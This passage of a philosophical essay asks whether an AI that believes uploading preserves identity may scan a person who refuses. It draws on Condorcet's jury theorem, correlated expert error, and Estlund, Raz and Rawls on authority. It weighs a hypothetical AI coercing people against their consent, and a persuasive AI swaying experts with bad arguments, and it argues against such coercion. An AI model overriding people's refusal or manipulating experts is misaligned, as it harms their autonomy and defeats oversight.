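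The same goes for customers. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey of people interested in cryonics in which about half thought that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. That is a higher share than among philosophers, though the questions differed. The share might be higher still if belief in uploading were the only reason to sign up, but some customers hope instead that doctors will repair their bodies. Selection can begin even earlier, since psychologists have found that people who know a lot of science fiction approve more strongly of uploading.

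Selection doesn't show that the practitioners are wrong, and some people in the field are cautious. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a paper on preservation, says it is unresolved whether intact neural structure is enough to preserve memory, let alone personal identity. It describes an experiment in which nematode worms retained a learned behaviour after being frozen and revived. One of the paper's authors ran that experiment, and nobody has independently repeated it. Even if others confirm the result, the worms kept their bodies, like the aneurysm patients in Hayworth's essay, so their revival doesn't show whether people would survive uploading.

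### Can a crowd of experts be more reliable than each expert?

An AI might hope to learn more by combining many uncertain opinions. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the jury theorem. It applies when a question has two possible answers, every juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the jurors' errors are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority on a jury of five is right 59 per cent of the time, and the majority on a jury of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

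If philosophers met these conditions, their survey would make it practically certain that uploading is death, because 551 of the 830 who picked a side said it is. Someone who favours uploading would correctly reply that philosophers don't meet the conditions, but Ben could give the same reply if the numbers were ever reversed.

Nobody knows whether philosophers do better than chance when they judge whether a person would survive uploading. If each juror is right only 45 per cent of the time, Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the majority of a 1,001-member jury is almost certain to be wrong. We can't check philosophers' record on survival as we would check a weather forecaster's, because nobody knows the correct answers. Experts can also do worse than chance when they share a persuasive mistake, as doctors did for centuries when they bled their patients.

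The experts' errors are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose that each expert's estimate has a variance of *v* (a measure of how far it tends to stray), and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average of *n* such estimates is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. If the errors were independent, the average of *m* estimates would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the group is worth:

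*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 1,000 experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000 divided by 200.8, or about five. Asking more experts barely helps.

| Experts consulted | Worth if *r* = 0.05 | Worth if *r* = 0.2 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The formula describes averages rather than majority votes, so it gives only a rough idea of how much evidence a vote provides. But if 1,000 philosophers provide about as much evidence as five independent ones, and each is right 55 per cent of the time, their majority is right closer to 59 per cent of the time than to the 99.9 per cent expected if all 1,000 were independent.

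Nobody has measured *r* for opinions about uploading, but it is probably well above zero. About 80 per cent of the philosophers who completed the survey placed themselves in the analytic tradition, and 56 per cent worked in the United States. Most probably learned the same few thought experiments at university, so if Parfit's case of the divided brain is misleading, many of them are likely to have made the same mistake.

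Experts may take a long time to agree. Among people who answered the same questions in the 2009 and 2020 surveys, most net shifts in opinion were under two percentage points.

### If the experts are right, may they rule?

Suppose the experts agree that Ben would survive, their reasons are excellent, and they are right. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund imagines a person replying to an expert who wants to rule him, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" On his argument, being right would still not put the experts in charge of Ben.

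Estlund was answering the case for rule by the wise, which he breaks into three claims: there are right answers to political questions, some people know those answers better than others, and their knowledge gives them authority over the rest. He is willing to grant the first two, but calls the step from expertise to authority a fallacy. People rarely take this step in ordinary life. A nutritionist may know exactly what Ben should eat, and Ben may be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to make him follow her advice.

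On Estlund's view, anyone who claims authority over others needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. Not every point of view qualifies, so a man who thinks his neighbours exist to serve him gets no veto. But people with qualified views can disagree about who the experts are. Even if everyone agreed that educated people usually judge better, someone could reasonably worry that the educated group shared a hidden bias that outweighed its learning. About 67 per cent of the philosophers in the survey, for example, accepted or leaned towards atheism. A believer who thinks her soul would not follow a scan can admit that they argue better than she does and still doubt that, as a group, they would judge that question fairly.

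The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the experts a better argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He holds that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying the first than by relying on his own judgement. A hiker should follow a mountain guide's instructions because he has his own reasons not to fall. Ben has his own reasons to go on living, so if the AI knows how he can do that, perhaps he should obey it too. But Raz adds that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. If people may choose their own husband or wife, even badly, it would be odd to stop them deciding whether to have their brains destroyed on the grounds that the decision is too important.

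Estlund also thinks that people can sometimes come under an authority they have refused. In one of his examples, a flight attendant gives orders to passengers after a crash so that they can help the injured. Estlund thinks that if it would be wrong for a passenger to refuse her authority, refusing doesn't free him from it. An AI could not easily use this argument against Ben, because the passenger has a duty to help injured people, and Ben's refusal doesn't leave anyone without such help. The AI would have to prove that Ben had a duty to be uploaded, not only that he was wrong about survival.

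### Reasons that Ben could accept

John Rawls explained in *Political Liberalism* (1993) why free people are unlikely to converge on one view of such matters, however honestly they think. The evidence is complex, people weigh it differently, important concepts are vague, and the life each person has led partly shapes their judgement. Rawls concluded that a free society will always contain several reasonable religious and philosophical doctrines. He thought that when citizens use state power over one another on the most basic questions, they should rely on reasons that people who hold these different doctrines could reasonably accept.

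Everybody values life, but "Ben would die without uploading" supports scanning him only if he would survive the scan, and that claim depends on a particular theory of what a person is. A judge could not explain this reason to Ben without first asking him to give up his own theory. By contrast, "you may not destroy a healthy man's brain without his permission" makes sense to Ana, Ben and their priest.

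An AI can't show that Ben's doctrine is unreasonable, in Rawls's sense, by pointing out that experts have refuted it. Rawls calls people reasonable if they will live with others on fair terms and accept that honest people can disagree, whether or not their theories are true. Ben meets this standard, because he thinks that Ana is about to die and still doesn't try to stop her. People who broke into the data centre to destroy the scanner would not meet it, even if they were right about survival. Most philosophers seem to accept the idea behind this standard. In the 2020 survey, 70.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

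Critics of Rawls find it perverse to ignore a true reason just because some people reject it. If the AI knows that Ben would live for a thousand years as an upload, they argue, deferring to those who disagree would mean letting him die. The objection is serious, but Rawls's principle limits only the use of force. The AI can still tell Ben what it knows, publish its arguments and offer him the scan every year. Rawls wrote about citizens and governments rather than machines, but an AI that can scan a whole town has more power over Ben than any government has had, so it is hard to see why it should need less justification.

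### But the law already decides who is dead

Governments enforce disputed views of death. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed that doctors treat brain-dead patients as dead, and legislatures later wrote similar standards into law. Most of these laws apply even to people who reject the standard, though New Jersey allows a religious exemption. The AI might argue that if experts can help decide that a patient whose body is still warm on a ventilator is dead, they can also decide that an upload is Ben.

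The Harvard committee combined a medical judgement with a decision about what to do. Doctors could say as experts that these patients would never wake up. Whether that made them dead was a further question, and the committee openly gave practical reasons for its answer, including the burden on hospitals and the need to settle when surgeons could take organs for transplant. The law had to draw a line somewhere, because hospitals must decide whether to switch off a ventilator and a patient's wife needs to know whether she is legally a widow.

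The town will need some rules like this too. If Ana uploads, somebody must decide whether her upload owns her house, is still married to her husband and can collect her pension, or whether her life insurance should pay out. A court could treat the upload as Ana for these purposes without claiming to have discovered that it is her. But no such rule requires anyone to scan Ben. While he is in his body, everyone agrees that he is alive and owns his house, so there is nothing for a rule to settle.

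In 1984, a British government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock faced a similar dispute while recommending rules on fertility treatment and embryo research. The committee thought that the question of when a person's life begins mixed fact with moral judgement, so it asked instead how people ought to treat embryos, and recommended a 14-day limit on research. Many critics said this avoided the real issue, but it gave the law a workable rule while people went on arguing. The town could likewise ask what the AI may do to Ben while nobody knows whether he would survive.

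### When the expert is the AI

The AI might say that human experts' views are irrelevant because it understands personal identity better than all of them. Alignment researchers have discussed whether to build an AI of this kind. In a 2025 online exchange, one of them argued that it may be impossible to make a powerful AI share a person's values unless it contains, in effect, an emulation of that person. He proposed starting with emulations of at least ten or so people, and thought they could work out hard philosophical questions once the immediate danger from AI had passed.

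A critic objected that this plan relied on a disputed assumption about ethics, and doubted that people could settle the dispute in time. The critic would prefer to pause AI until someone had solved metaphilosophy "in a clear way", and only then build an AI with exceptional philosophical ability to help with the rest. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical questions are and how to answer them. The critic expected the pause to last at least several decades, and thought people should probably make themselves more intelligent first.

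The researcher liked the idea of a pause but doubted it could last that long, because computing power keeps getting cheaper, which would make a ban harder to enforce. He also wasn't sure anyone could solve metaphilosophy, and said he didn't know how to build a safe philosophical assistant. When he suggested choosing the first uploads for their philosophical competence, the critic replied that such people would not represent humanity, partly because they are more likely to be atheists. This objection resembles Estlund's worry about hidden bias.

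Neither of them was discussing what to do with people who refuse to be uploaded. But the order in which the critic wants the work done matters for Ben. If nobody yet knows how to tell a good answer in philosophy from a convincing one, anyone who accepts what an AI announces as the truth about survival is trusting a method that nobody has checked. People like Omar would go on dying while the philosophers worked, which is a reason to let volunteers upload in the meantime, but Ben isn't asking anyone to hurry.

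### How could anyone check the AI's verdict?

Suppose the AI has correctly predicted the results of 10,000 experiments on the brain, and it says that people survive destructive uploading. People should trust what it says about how much a scan records, but its record doesn't show that it is right about survival. A second AI could have the same record and hold a biological theory of survival, because the two theories predict the same experimental results.

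The AI could instead offer a proof. In mathematics, software can check every step of an argument, even one that no human could have found. The researcher in the exchange mentions this as a way to get useful work from an untrusted AI, but is pessimistic about using it for anything softer than mathematics. If the AI offered a proof that people survive uploading, software could confirm that the conclusion followed from the premises. People would still have to judge the premises, such as the claim that Dave survives every step of his gradual replacement.

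Examiners could also test the AI on questions that philosophers had already settled, after removing the answers from its training data, but they would have trouble finding enough of them. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published an attack on the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In a simple case of the same kind, someone reads the right time from a stopped clock. She has a justified true belief about the time but doesn't seem to know it. Philosophers often cite Gettier's paper as an example of progress, yet 23.6 per cent of those who answered a question about knowledge in the 2020 survey still accepted or leaned towards the theory he attacked.

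Asking several AIs would help only if they were likely to make different mistakes. If ten of them had learned from the same books and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, their agreement would provide about as much evidence as that of 1.1 independent AIs. Their makers could lower the correlation by training some on very different books, such as one set with no modern work on personal identity and another drawn mostly from Buddhist philosophy. If all ten still reached the same conclusion through different arguments, their agreement would be worth taking seriously. But they would all have learned from human writing, and could all have picked up a mistake that nearly every human makes.

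A persuasive AI might change experts' minds with a bad argument, so the test needs a control. This applies even to perhaps the most impressive evidence, the conversion of people who had spent their careers defending the opposite view. Imagine 1,000 philosophers who are undecided about uploading. The AI tries to convince 500 of them, chosen at random, that a person survives uploading, and tries just as hard to convince the other 500 that the person dies. If it convinces 400 in the first group and 390 in the second, the experiment has measured the AI's skill as a debater. If the numbers are 400 and 60, the case for survival is probably the stronger one, at least to philosophers, who might still share a bias that makes it seem so. Someone other than the AI would have to run the experiment and make sure that the AI tried equally hard on both sides.

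Ana might look at this evidence and decide to trust the AI, much as a patient trusts a surgeon whose work she can't follow. She would be relying on its judgement about her own life, and she could withdraw at any time before the scan. Ben can look at the same evidence and decide it isn't enough. If the AI thinks he is being stubborn, it can ask him what evidence would change his mind and try to find it.
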